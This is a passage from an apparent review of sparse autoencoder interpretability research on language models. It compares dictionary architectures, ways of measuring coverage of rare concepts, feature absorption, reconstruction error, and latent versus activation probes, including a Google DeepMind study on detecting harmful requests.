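He et al. compared the main dictionaries, as of October 2024, for models with around 8 billion parameters or more. The largest, for Claude 3 Sonnet, had 34 million latents.

| Project | Model | Layers covered | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Claude 3 Sonnet | The middle one | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | One late layer | 128,000, 1 million and 16 million |
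| Gemma Scope (Google) | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | All | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | All | 32,000 and 128,000 |

At the same activation width, training a dictionary of a billion latents on a trillion tokens would take about 1,500 times as much compute as OpenAI's run with 16 million latents and 40 billion tokens.

Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries, a small one and a large one for each of four training positions in each of the model's 32 layers. These positions include the attention output and the running total after the layer. Together, the dictionaries have about 21 million latents, fewer than the largest Claude dictionary.

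Those 21 million latents cover less than a single dictionary of 21 million would. Each of the larger dictionaries has about 131,000 latents, so the rule would put its threshold near one in 131,000 tokens, or about once per novel. Dictionaries for other layers probably cover many of the same common concepts. An open suite saves other researchers from training their own dictionaries and lets them follow a concept through the model, but it covers far fewer rare concepts than a single large dictionary.

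### Sending each token to an expert

The encoder is the bottleneck because it compares every activation with every latent. Most of these comparisons are unnecessary, since a token about cheese probably doesn't need to be checked against a million latents for computer code. Mudide and colleagues avoid many of them with a Switch autoencoder, which uses the mixture-of-experts design from language models.

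1. The dictionary is a set of smaller TopK autoencoders, called experts.
2. A small network, the router, computes a probability for each expert from the activation.
3. The expert with the highest probability reconstructs the activation, and the others do nothing.
4. The router's probability multiplies the reconstruction, so training can adjust the router along with the experts.

An extra loss term trains the router to send about the same number of tokens to each expert. With $E$ experts of equal size, the work per token falls by almost a factor of $E$. A billion latents split among 1,000 experts would take about $10^{23}$ operations on a trillion tokens, even without sparse kernels. The memory for the weights would stay the same, because every expert still has to be stored.

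With perfect routing, splitting the dictionary among experts would lose no rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would always go to the same expert, which handles a thousandth of all tokens, so it would occur once in every million tokens that expert handles. Since the expert has a million latents, the one-over-$N$ rule would give the same threshold as for an undivided dictionary.

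Real routers don't separate concepts this cleanly. If a router split a concept's examples evenly among ten experts, each expert would need its own latent for the concept and would be trained on only a tenth of the examples. Common features appear alongside almost all others, so many experts need copies of them. If each of the 1,000 experts needed copies of 100,000 common latents, the copies would take up a tenth of the dictionary.

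Mudide and colleagues tested the design on one layer of GPT-2 small, using about 820 million tokens. It often matched the error of an ordinary TopK autoencoder while using about a tenth of the computing power. When both had the same total number of latents, the new design had higher error, although the gap narrowed as the dictionaries grew. Between 5% and 10% of its latents were near-duplicates of another latent, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, while the ordinary autoencoder had none.

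Mudide and colleagues did not test coverage of rare concepts, but one of their results gives some reason for concern. With the same total number of latents, explanations of Switch latents were better at predicting where the latents fire but worse at predicting where they don't. They interpret this as a bias towards duplicates of frequent features, which would leave fewer latents for rare features.

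Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, found less benefit from the Switch design. On the same layer of GPT-2, it did no better than an ordinary TopK autoencoder with the same computing power, despite having 32 times as many latents. Their experts had only 768 latents each, whereas Mudide and colleagues' experts had 24,576 in their equal-compute comparison. Such small experts may have little room for other features after copying the common ones.

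Xu and colleagues changed the design in two ways. Their router selects several experts, which then compete for the same limited number of active latents. They also split each expert's encoder weights into the average over its latents and the deviations from that average, and let training amplify the deviations, which makes the latents within an expert less alike. They report 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than earlier mixture-of-experts autoencoders. Most of the gain came from using two active experts instead of one.

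The error was also lower on a set of specialised biomedical questions, the closest this study comes to testing rare material. This is still a weak test of coverage, because a dictionary can reconstruct such text better by improving its latents for scientific language in general, without gaining a latent for any particular disease.

### Searching in stages

Arranging the latents in a hierarchy also avoids comparing an activation with every latent. If the text isn't about dogs, the autoencoder can skip the latents for individual breeds. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small autoencoder to each latent of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The top-level latents are computed first, and a small autoencoder runs only if its parent latent is active. It then selects one sublatent, such as "corgi", and adds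 that sublatent's contribution to that of the parent, "dog".

The small autoencoders work in few dimensions, so they add little compute. With 64 sublatents per parent, a billion latents would need about 16 million parents, and training would take roughly $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations without sparse kernels. This design would also save memory, because each sublatent needs only a short vector instead of one with 8,192 entries.

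Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion activations from Gemma 2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in several languages. It reconstructed the activations better than an ordinary TopK autoencoder, both with 16 and with 64 sublatents per parent. One parent latent responded to mentions of marriage in several languages, with separate sublatents for divorce and engagement.

This design could help with rare concepts that belong to a common category, since sublatents compete only with others under the same parent. Beryllium would need one of the 64 sublatents under "chemical element" and would not compete with every variety of text about San Francisco. But there are 118 elements, so the rarest might still have no sublatent. A rare concept with no suitable parent would need its own top-level latent, and with 16 million of those the frequency threshold would be near one in 16 million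 tokens. The improvement in reconstruction doesn't show which of these effects matters more.

*Tree SAE* (2026) lets the number of sublatents per parent vary. During training, it moves sublatents to parents that are active often or reconstruct poorly. This reduces the number of dead latents, but it could restore the bias toward common concepts, because a frequently active parent can receive more sublatents than a rare one even if the rare one has more distinctions left to capture. The reported comparisons cover feature splitting, loss and errors in the hierarchy.

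### Building latents from pairs

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov et al., 2025) reduces the encoder's computation by building latents from pairs of detectors. The method divides the detectors into groups and splits each group into two lists. Each pairing of a detector from one list with a detector from the other gives a latent, which can fire only if both detectors do. Two lists of four detectors give 16 latents, so the encoder computes half as many values from the activation as it would with one detector per latent, and longer lists reduce the computation further.

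In tests on two small open models, the design cut the encoder's computation by more than 40% while lowering explained variance by less than 1%. The decoder still has a separate direction for every latent, so the design saves memory only in the encoder.

The latents also fired less often than those of an ordinary TopK autoencoder, responded to a narrower range of tokens and were easier to explain. This looks promising for rare concepts, but a latent that requires two conditions will fire less often than one that requires only one of them. Such a latent might represent a rare concept that an ordinary dictionary misses, or a narrower version of a common one. One way to tell would be to train both kinds of dictionary with the same compute and count how many concepts on a fixed list of rare ones have a latent in each.

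### The cost in text

All these designs reduce the compute per token, but a rare concept still has to occur often enough for a latent to learn it. Templeton and colleagues therefore hoped for methods that need fewer examples as well as less compute. One idea is to use gradients, which show how the activation affects the model's predictions. An ordinary autoencoder learns only from the activation's size and direction, so it might miss a faint feature that strongly affects the output. Anthropic's researchers briefly tried adding gradient information in a one-layer model and found features that seemed about as good as the usual ones, but they did not consider the result conclusive.

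Without such a method, the supply of text becomes a limit. Collecting a thousand examples of a concept that occurs once in 10 billion tokens would take 10 trillion tokens, two-thirds of what Llama 3.1 was trained on. That whole training set would contain only about 150 examples of a concept ten times rarer, regardless of how much computation was available. Training the dictionary on text selected to contain the concept would avoid this limit, but only for concepts that someone had thought to look for.

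## Measuring how many known concepts a dictionary covers

To compare how many rare concepts two dictionaries have found, researchers usually measure coverage, the share of a given list of concepts for which a dictionary has a matching latent. Published results range from 5% for the squares of a game board to 92% for types of land in satellite images. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers define a match. Most of the lists contain only fairly common concepts.

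### The choices behind a coverage figure

Coverage depends on the list of concepts, the rule for matching latents to concepts, the score at which a match counts, and the baseline. Let $s(c, i)$ be a score for how well latent $i$ matches concept $c$, and let $\tau$ be the cut-off. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of listed concepts } c \text{ with } \max_i s(c,i) \ge \tau}{\text{number of listed concepts}}$$

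Some researchers skip the cut-off and average the best scores instead. The invented F1 scores below, where 1 is a perfect match, show how much each choice can matter.

| Concept | Best single latent | Best three latents together | Best latent, untrained dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Digits | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Sarcasm | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Chemical elements | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
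| Beryllium | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Coverage at a cut-off of 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Coverage at a cut-off of 0.7 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

With one latent per concept, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 halves coverage. Allowing three latents per concept recovers the chemical elements. Dropping beryllium from the list, perhaps because the text has too few examples to score it, raises coverage at the 0.5 cut-off from 80% to 100% without any change to the dictionary. The trained dictionary does only slightly better on digits than the untrained one, so its match on digits is weak evidence of learning. If a concept counted only when training improved its score by at least 0.2, single-latent coverage at the 0.5 cut-off would fall to 60%.

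A rule that combines latents can count a concept as detected when any latent in a group fires, which suits a concept that has split into several narrower latents. It can also require all of them to fire, so that "blue" and "square" together detect blue squares. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse this stricter rule in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. By their counting argument, about 45,000 latents are enough to give each of a billion concepts its own combination of one or two latents. They caution that having enough combinations doesn't guarantee that any of them picks out the right text. If some activation without the concept is a weighted average of activations with it, no combination of ReLU latents under this rule can isolate the concept exactly.

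### Specificity and sensitivity

F1 combines two properties that Turner, Jermyn and Batson of Anthropic define in a note from July 2024. Specificity is the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. Sensitivity is the probability that the latent fires when the concept is present. (Machine-learning papers usually call these precision and recall, and medical statistics uses "specificity" for something else.) In these terms,

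$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

Specificity is easier to check than sensitivity, because one can read the text on which a latent fires. To measure sensitivity, one has to find examples of the concept without using the latent. The tests on London boroughs and chemical elements relied on explanations of what activates each latent, so they didn't measure sensitivity. A latent counted as the one for Hackney could fail to fire on most mentions of Hackney.

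Turner, Jermyn and Batson tested four example latents from Templeton and colleagues: those for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each from 0 to 10. A latent counted as detecting the concept if it fired anywhere in a relevant snippet.

This procedure found too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge to score its latent. The other three latents did not fire on most of the relevant passages, including some that Claude rated 9 or 10. The brain-science latent did not fire on a passage about molecules that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue, and the tourism latent did not fire on one about Angkor Wat.

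These latents still ranked among the most sensitive 0.1% to 10% in the dictionary. Some other latents were more sensitive, but often less specific. For transit infrastructure, the most sensitive latent was hard to interpret. A latent can be highly sensitive just because it fires often. One that fires at random on one token in 100 will fire at least once in 72% of 128-token snippets, whatever they are about.

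A dictionary can still cover a concept when one latent has poor sensitivity to it. In a note they present as preliminary, Turner, Jermyn and Batson found other latents that fired where the highlighted ones did not, such as one that responds near the word "brain". But even several latents together did not account for every clear example. They called for more investigation and thought that, in the worst case, the dictionaries might fail to capture the breadth of Claude 3 Sonnet's knowledge about important topics.

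In an August 2024 note, Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly of Anthropic report the same problem with pairs of similar sentences. A "flower" latent, for example, might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another. In their test, Claude writes two sentences that are as alike as possible except that only one involves a given concept. For each latent that fires on only one of the sentences, Claude then predicts which one. The test measures how well people or models understand the latents, so a dictionary could score well and still cover few concepts.

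Sensitivity is hard to measure for rare concepts mainly because there are too few examples. The 160,000 snippets contain about 20 million tokens, so a concept that occurs about once in 12 million tokens, the threshold for the largest Claude dictionary, would appear in them once or twice. Estimating sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 examples, which would require rating more than 9 million snippets. Searching for the concept's name would take much less work, but it would select passages that name the concept outright, where a latent is probably most likely to fire.

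Specificity is also harder to achieve for rare concepts. Suppose a latent fires every time a concept at that threshold appears, but also on one in a million unrelated tokens. Only about 8% of its firings would involve the concept, yet it would look almost perfect on a test set where half the examples contain the concept. Many tests use such balanced sets, so their scores can greatly overstate how useful a latent for a rare concept would be on ordinary text.

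### Feature absorption

A latent's sensitivity can fall as the dictionary grows. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for chemical elements. A larger dictionary adds a latent for carbon, and the element latent stops firing on text about carbon, even though carbon is an element. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) study this effect, called feature absorption, in *A is for Absorption*.

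The sparsity penalty can favour this arrangement. Suppose text about carbon contains an "element" direction and a perpendicular "carbon" direction, each with strength 2, and let the penalty weight $\lambda$ be 1. By the earlier formula, a latent that represents a direction of strength $a$ leaves a loss of $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. With separate latents for "element" and "carbon", the loss on each mention of carbon is

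$$2 \times (2 - 0.25) = 3.5$$

A single latent can point along the sum of the two directions, which has strength $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.83$. If the general latent stays silent, the loss is only

$$2.83 - 0.25 = 2.58$$

Both arrangements reconstruct the activation about equally well, but the second activates one latent instead of two. The encoder can keep the general latent inactive by giving it a negative weight along the carbon direction. In a TopK autoencoder, the second arrangement also frees one of the K places for another latent.

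If the elements with their own latents account for 60% of all mentions of elements, the general latent fires on only the other 40%. Even if it never fires on anything else, its F1 falls from 1 to 0.57. With a cut-off of 0.7 and one latent per concept, the larger dictionary would gain a match for carbon but lose the one for "chemical element". Counting the general latent and its narrower replacements together would restore the lost match, if someone knows which latents to include.

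Absorption requires a narrower latent, so it should mostly affect subtopics common enough to have one. If absorption left gaps in a general latent for deception, that latent would tend to miss familiar forms of deception. Rare forms, if any latent responds to them, would be more likely to activate the general one.

### Board games

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen et al., 2024) proposes new measures of dictionary quality, using models trained on records of chess and Othello games. The measures test how well dictionaries recover properties of the board that the records never state directly. Board games suit this purpose because the board has a definite state at every move and researchers can list all the possible states of each square. In ordinary text, people can disagree about whether a passage is sarcastic or what counts as deception.

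In the best-known result of this kind, reported in *Research Report*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Aizi found latents for only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT, a small model trained on Othello moves. The features represent whether each of 60 squares is empty, occupied by one player, or occupied by the other. Earlier work had shown that detectors trained on labelled activations can read the board from such a model, so the information was available to the dictionary.

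The cut-off in that count was demanding. It used AUROC, the probability that a latent's value is higher on a random example with the feature than on a random example without it, where guessing scores 0.5. A latent had to score above 0.9. If a latent never fires without the feature and has sensitivity $s$, its AUROC is

$$\frac{1 + s}{2}$$

so a perfectly specific latent would need a sensitivity above 80%. A later run on an earlier layer gave up to 30 latents above the cut-off, which suggests that the choice of layer also matters.

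Rarity can't explain this result. Every square is always in one of its three states, so on average each state is present a third of the time. The difficulty may instead be that too many features are present at once. Sixty of the 180 features are present at every move, while a sparse dictionary is trained to describe each activation with as few latents as possible. One latent for a common pattern of several pieces could replace several latents for single squares. The dictionary might then represent much of the board's state without having a latent for any particular square.

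This would also help explain why other researchers judge sparse autoencoders more favorably on the same game. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares them with linear probes, which are detectors trained on labels. It concludes that the autoencoders capture features built from several parts more robustly, while the probes mainly find features useful for classification. Aizi's count measures whether a dictionary divides information into the same units as the person who wrote the list, so a low score doesn't show whether the information is missing or arranged differently.

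### Labelled text and photographs

OpenAI tested dictionaries on 61 classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment or language of a text. For each task, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to each latent's value alone. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports the prediction error of the best latent for each task, averaged over all tasks. For GPT-2 small, dictionaries with more latents generally had lower error, and latents had substantially lower error than single entries of the activation.

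Larger dictionaries may score better partly because they have more latents that could match a concept by chance. But the scores of GPT-4 dictionaries also improved during training, while the number of latents stayed the same, so extra latents can't explain that improvement.

The test uses each latent's value before the encoder sets the small ones to zero. A latent can therefore score well on a task even if it hardly ever fires on the relevant text, so the score measures the encoder's directions better than it measures sensitivity. The tasks also concern fairly common properties of text. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

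Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, whose bird study was described earlier, tried to separate real matches from chance ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, they matched 312 labelled attributes of birds and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes to latents in dictionaries for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. Because larger untrained dictionaries score higher, they subtracted the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size from each result.

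They also allowed up to three latents per concept, each added to cover examples the others had missed, and this gave better matches than a single latent. For birds and CLIP, the adjusted scores peaked at 256 latents for Matryoshka dictionaries, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK, and were lower in larger dictionaries. On everyday scenes, the scores mostly kept rising or levelled off as dictionaries grew. Detectors trained on the labels did much better in both cases, so the embeddings contained information about the attributes that the matched latents did not recover.

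A latent can match a concept well by responding to something that often appears with it. In one dictionary, the latent matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore made about 2,900 pairs of bird pictures that differed in one attribute, such as whether the breast was plain or spotted, and checked whether the matched latents responded to the change. For TopK dictionaries, matches with the labels improved up to a size of 2,048 latents, but the response to the changed attributes peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply.

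Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but their bird results may not apply to language models. As the BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries grew, their reconstruction error on new bird pictures rose, which suggests that there were too few pictures to train the larger ones. A language-model dictionary trained on billions of tokens might not have this problem. Still, the bird results show that researchers can't assume a better match means a better representation of the concept.

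### Satellite maps and the choice of baseline

The clearest example of how the scoring rule affects coverage comes from a model of satellite images, not a language model. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) studied AlphaEarth, a Google model that describes each 10-metre square of land with 64 numbers based on a year of satellite images. They trained dictionaries of 1,024 latents on these descriptions, with about 16 latents active per square, and compared them with 159 classes from existing maps, such as forest, crop and road types.

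A class counted as covered if any latent reached a given AUROC for it. Latents that marked a class by staying silent counted too.

| Representation | Classes covered at 0.60 | Classes covered at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Original 64 numbers | 151 | 147 |
| Matryoshka | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK | 140 | 116 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 111 | 87 |
| BatchTopK with a fixed random decoder | 129 | 110 |
| Untrained random dictionary | 120 | 88 |

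On this measure, the original numbers score higher than every dictionary, and the untrained dictionary scores higher than the trained ReLU one. At the lower cut-off, BatchTopK covers 88% of the classes, but only 20 more than the untrained dictionary. At the higher cut-off, it covers fewer classes, but its lead over the untrained dictionary grows to 28. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

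The original numbers get such high coverage because the rule lets one number match many classes. When Benson and colleagues sorted the classes into 20 broad groups, the typical number matched 12 of them. But 88% of the live Matryoshka latents matched at most one group, including 80% that matched none. Someone who wants to know what a particular latent means would probably prefer the dictionary, despite its lower coverage.

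The scoring rule also penalizes narrow latents. A latent that fires on 10% of the squares in a class and nowhere else has an AUROC of 0.55, too low to count at either cut-off. It would have to fire on 30% of the squares in the class to reach 0.65. Because the average latent fires on only 1.6% of all squares, many would fail for broad classes such as "forest" even if they responded perfectly to one kind of forest. A larger dictionary that divided its concepts more finely could therefore score worse while containing more information.

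This may partly explain why single latents beat single entries of the activation in OpenAI's test but not here. OpenAI used the latents' values before the encoder discarded most of them, which removes the disadvantage of rarely firing. The two tests also used very different models and tasks.

The size of the list may be the most important number for rare concepts. The 159 classes included only those that appeared often enough in the sample to score, and Anthropic left the Golden Gate Bridge out of its sensitivity test because it appeared too rarely. A study can therefore report high coverage partly because it leaves out the concepts that a dictionary is most likely to miss.

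### Concepts missing from the list

Even with unlimited examples, a coverage test can only check for concepts that someone has listed. Anthropic's sentence-pair test uses about a hundred, from apples and quantum tunnelling to anthrax, gaslighting and "a person deceiving another person". The list doesn't include, for example, a model recognising that it is being tested. That would be easy to add, but there may be other dangers that nobody has thought of. Zhang and colleagues cite the view that models also have concepts that people have no words for, and no list in ordinary language could include those.

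Board games only partly avoid this problem. Researchers can list every state of the board, but a model trained on games might also represent the players' skill or a strategy that no human player has named.

Instead of thinking up the list of concepts themselves, researchers could have raters name the concepts in randomly chosen passages, then check each one against the dictionary. They could estimate how much the list misses with Good–Turing estimation, which ecologists use to account for species missing from their surveys. The method uses the number of species, or here concepts, seen exactly once. If raters recorded 3,000 mentions of concepts, and 900 concepts came up only once, about 900/3,000, or 30%, of the mentions in new text would be of concepts missing from the list.

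This method estimates how much of the text involves unlisted concepts, not how many such concepts there are. If concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, a small share of the text could contain a huge number of unlisted concepts. The method also depends on raters noticing and naming concepts, so it can't detect those for which people have no words.

Another approach would compare dictionaries directly. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists mark one catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two dictionaries trained from different random starts could serve as the two catches. If each has $n$ latents and they share $m$, the estimated number of features is

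$$\frac{n^2}{m}$$

The Pythia-160M dictionaries described earlier shared about 65% of their latents, which would put the total at only about 1.5 times the size of one dictionary. But the overlap shrank as dictionaries grew, so larger dictionaries would give higher estimates for the same model.

The calculation assumes that every feature is equally likely to be found, but common features are much more likely to be found than rare ones. Two dictionaries tend to find the same common features and miss the same rare ones, which makes the estimate too low. Latents that appear in only one dictionary and correspond to no real feature make it too high. Without a way to measure these errors, the estimate can't establish how many features both dictionaries missed.

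## What happens to a concept that has no latent of its own

The fourth premise is that a concept without its own latent will be missed by anyone who relies on the dictionary. This is largely true for someone who reads the active latents, but much less so for someone who trains a classifier. If the model represents the concept, the information is still in the activation, and the dictionary splits it between latents for other things and the reconstruction error.

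### Where the information goes

Several broader latents can specify a concept together. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would jointly identify. Suppose activations have three entries, and these two latents have the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A text about New York City might give the activation (3, 2, 0), which the latents rebuild exactly with values of 3 and 2. A text about Chicago might give (3, 0, 0), and one about a village near Albany (0, 2, 0). Each latent is active for New York City and one other place, but of the three texts, only the one about New York City gives the two latents a sum above 4.

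A person reading the latents has to infer such a concept from a combination of them. With 300 active latents on a token, there are about 45,000 pairs to consider, and some combinations are ambiguous. Latents for deception, AI systems and software companies might all fire on either a text about a model misleading its developers or one about a company that lied about its AI product.

A concept can also look like one of its neighbours. Suppose activations have two entries, and the dictionary has a latent for magnesium with direction (1, 0) but none for beryllium, whose direction is (0.8, 0.6). A text in which beryllium has strength 2 gives the activation (1.6, 1.2). The magnesium latent fires at 1.6, and the error is (0, 1.2), or 36% of the activation's squared length. The reader sees magnesium, at a perfectly ordinary value, and has no reason to suspect a mistake. (Feature absorption, the subject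 of *A is for Absorption*, is a different effect, in which a narrow latent silences a broad one.)

If a concept's direction is at right angles to every latent, its presence doesn't change the values of the active latents. Suppose a rare concept has the direction (0, 0, 1) and appears with strength 1 in the text about New York City. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), but the two city latents still have values of 3 and 2, and the rare concept falls entirely in the error. The size of the error would reveal the concept here, because the error was previously zero. But a real dictionary leaves an error on almost every token. If that error already had a length of 2 at right angles to the concept, the concept would only raise it to about 2.24.

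### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to work out how much of the error consists of features that a dictionary hasn't learned. They studied dictionaries for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama-3.1-8B, using about 247,000 activations. For each dictionary, they looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation:

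$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

A matrix like this should be able to predict the contribution of a missing feature. In the last example, it would keep the third entry of the activation and set the other two to zero.

Depending on the dictionary, the best matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, which may explain some of this. But if the matrix were only correcting the length, its predictions would have a cosine similarity near 1 with the activation, and the actual similarity was about 0.5. Engels and colleagues infer that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn large parts of the activation space. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, and the activation could predict 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length.

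Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes with about the same number of active latents per token. In the middle layers, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. In other layers the unpredictable part seemed to shrink a little, but there were fewer dictionaries to compare. Larger dictionaries also had their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. The researchers conclude that the features still to be learned are mainly in the predictable part, and that adding latents may never remove the unpredictable part.

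To check whether the predictable and unpredictable parts of one dictionary's error differ, they trained a new sparse autoencoder on each. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on interpretability. These small differences suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer missing features, but not that it contains none.

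Rare features can also end up in the unpredictable part of the error. Suppose the missing features are so numerous that they contribute equally in every direction, that the features the dictionary has found do too, and that the missing ones account for 10% of the activation's variance. No matrix can then separate the two groups. The best prediction of the error that a matrix can make is a tenth of the activation, which accounts for only 10% of the error's variance. The other 90% would look unpredictable even though all of it came from missing features.

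If missing features fully explained the unpredictable part, it should shrink as dictionaries learn more features. It didn't in the middle layers, but the largest Gemma dictionaries have only about a million latents. If a model has a billion features, expanding a dictionary from 16,000 latents to a million might capture too few of the rare ones to make a visible difference.

### How the error affects the model

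Researchers can also study the error by replacing the original activation with its reconstruction inside the model. Wes Gurnee did this with GPT-2 small in 2024 and found that the reconstruction changed the model's next-token predictions much more than an equally large random change to the activation did. This suggested that dictionaries were systematically losing something important.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that the random change was too weak a comparison. Gurnee's random changes were equally likely to go in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They instead moved each activation along the difference between two other real activations, or between two artificial ones with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Over about 2 million tokens, these changes generally disturbed the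 predictions about as much as the reconstruction did. The match was close in the sixth layer but varied considerably in other layers.

On this evidence, reconstruction errors do about as much damage as other realistic changes of the same size. This removes one reason to think the errors contain many especially important features, but they aren't harmless noise either. Engels and colleagues similarly found that the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error each worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

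### A high score with a large error

A dictionary can have a high explained variance and still miss concepts, because the score can come almost entirely from one direction. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few token positions. These values can be mostly independent of the text, and they make other tokens attend to those positions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

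Dictionaries reconstruct this direction almost perfectly. If it accounts for a share $w$ of the variance, then

$$\text{share missed outside it} \approx \frac{\text{share missed overall}}{1 - w}$$

If 999 of 1,000 units of variance lie along the dominant direction, a dictionary that loses a third of the remaining unit loses only about 0.03% of the total. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, were close to this case. They explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction, an error about 890 times as large as the reported overall error.

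Qwen was the extreme case, and the dictionaries were small, with four latents for each entry of the activation. They were also trained on only 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Across the models that Delisle and Tan compared, similar dictionaries missed 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The problem also depends on which tokens are included. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen it was still 99.7%. Dictionaries released by other groups are less affected. In Google's Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the reported error, and some other groups rescale activations in ways that reduce the effect further.

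Delisle and Tan suggest removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In Qwen, this reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9%, but about 22% of the variance there remained unexplained. In the other models they tested, it reduced the error by between 0.8% and 4.9%.

When a third of the variance is unexplained, far more concepts could be missing than an error of 0.04% would suggest. The share of missing concepts isn't necessarily a third, because some of the error comes from imprecise reconstruction of common concepts.

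### Probes on activations and probes on latents

A probe is a detector trained on labelled examples. A probe trained on activations can use all the information in them, including what the dictionary leaves in its reconstruction error. A probe trained on latents has less information, because the encoder computes the latents from the activations and loses some of what they contain. It might still do better when examples are few or misleading, because the dictionary may already have separated the relevant concept from irrelevant ones.

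In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. Their ordinary probes included logistic regression and four other standard classifiers. For the probes on latents, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

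For each task, the researchers selected the probe that did best on a validation set, first from ordinary probes alone and then from ordinary and latent probes together. With up to 1,024 training examples, a latent probe did best on validation for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including latent probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data. Latent probes also gave no overall advantage with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, or with up to half of the labels wrong. On eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, latent probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

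One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A dictionary can therefore have a latent for a concept in one language but not in another.

Researchers at Anthropic had found that latent probes had a slight advantage when given each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, and the latent probes beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. But when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the latent probes won only 8.7% of the time.

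These tasks are a weak test of rare concepts. Performance hardly depended on the size of the dictionary, which ranged from 16,000 latents to a million, even though the one-over-$N$ rule implies that the largest dictionaries should cover concepts roughly 60 times rarer than the smallest ones do. So the tasks probably depend mostly on common concepts.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025, on a task closer to safety. They trained probes on a chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests from users. Some of these requests included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test used 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training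 data.

Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data well. Combinations of about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation instead of on selected latents. This is the most useful comparison for the fourth premise, because such a probe can use every latent at once and loses only the information in the reconstruction error. The loss in AUROC was about 0.002 on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, it was 0.048 for the original dictionary and 0.039 after training on chat data. The reconstruction therefore kept most of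 the information about harmful intent, but the error contained some that was useful on unfamiliar prompts.

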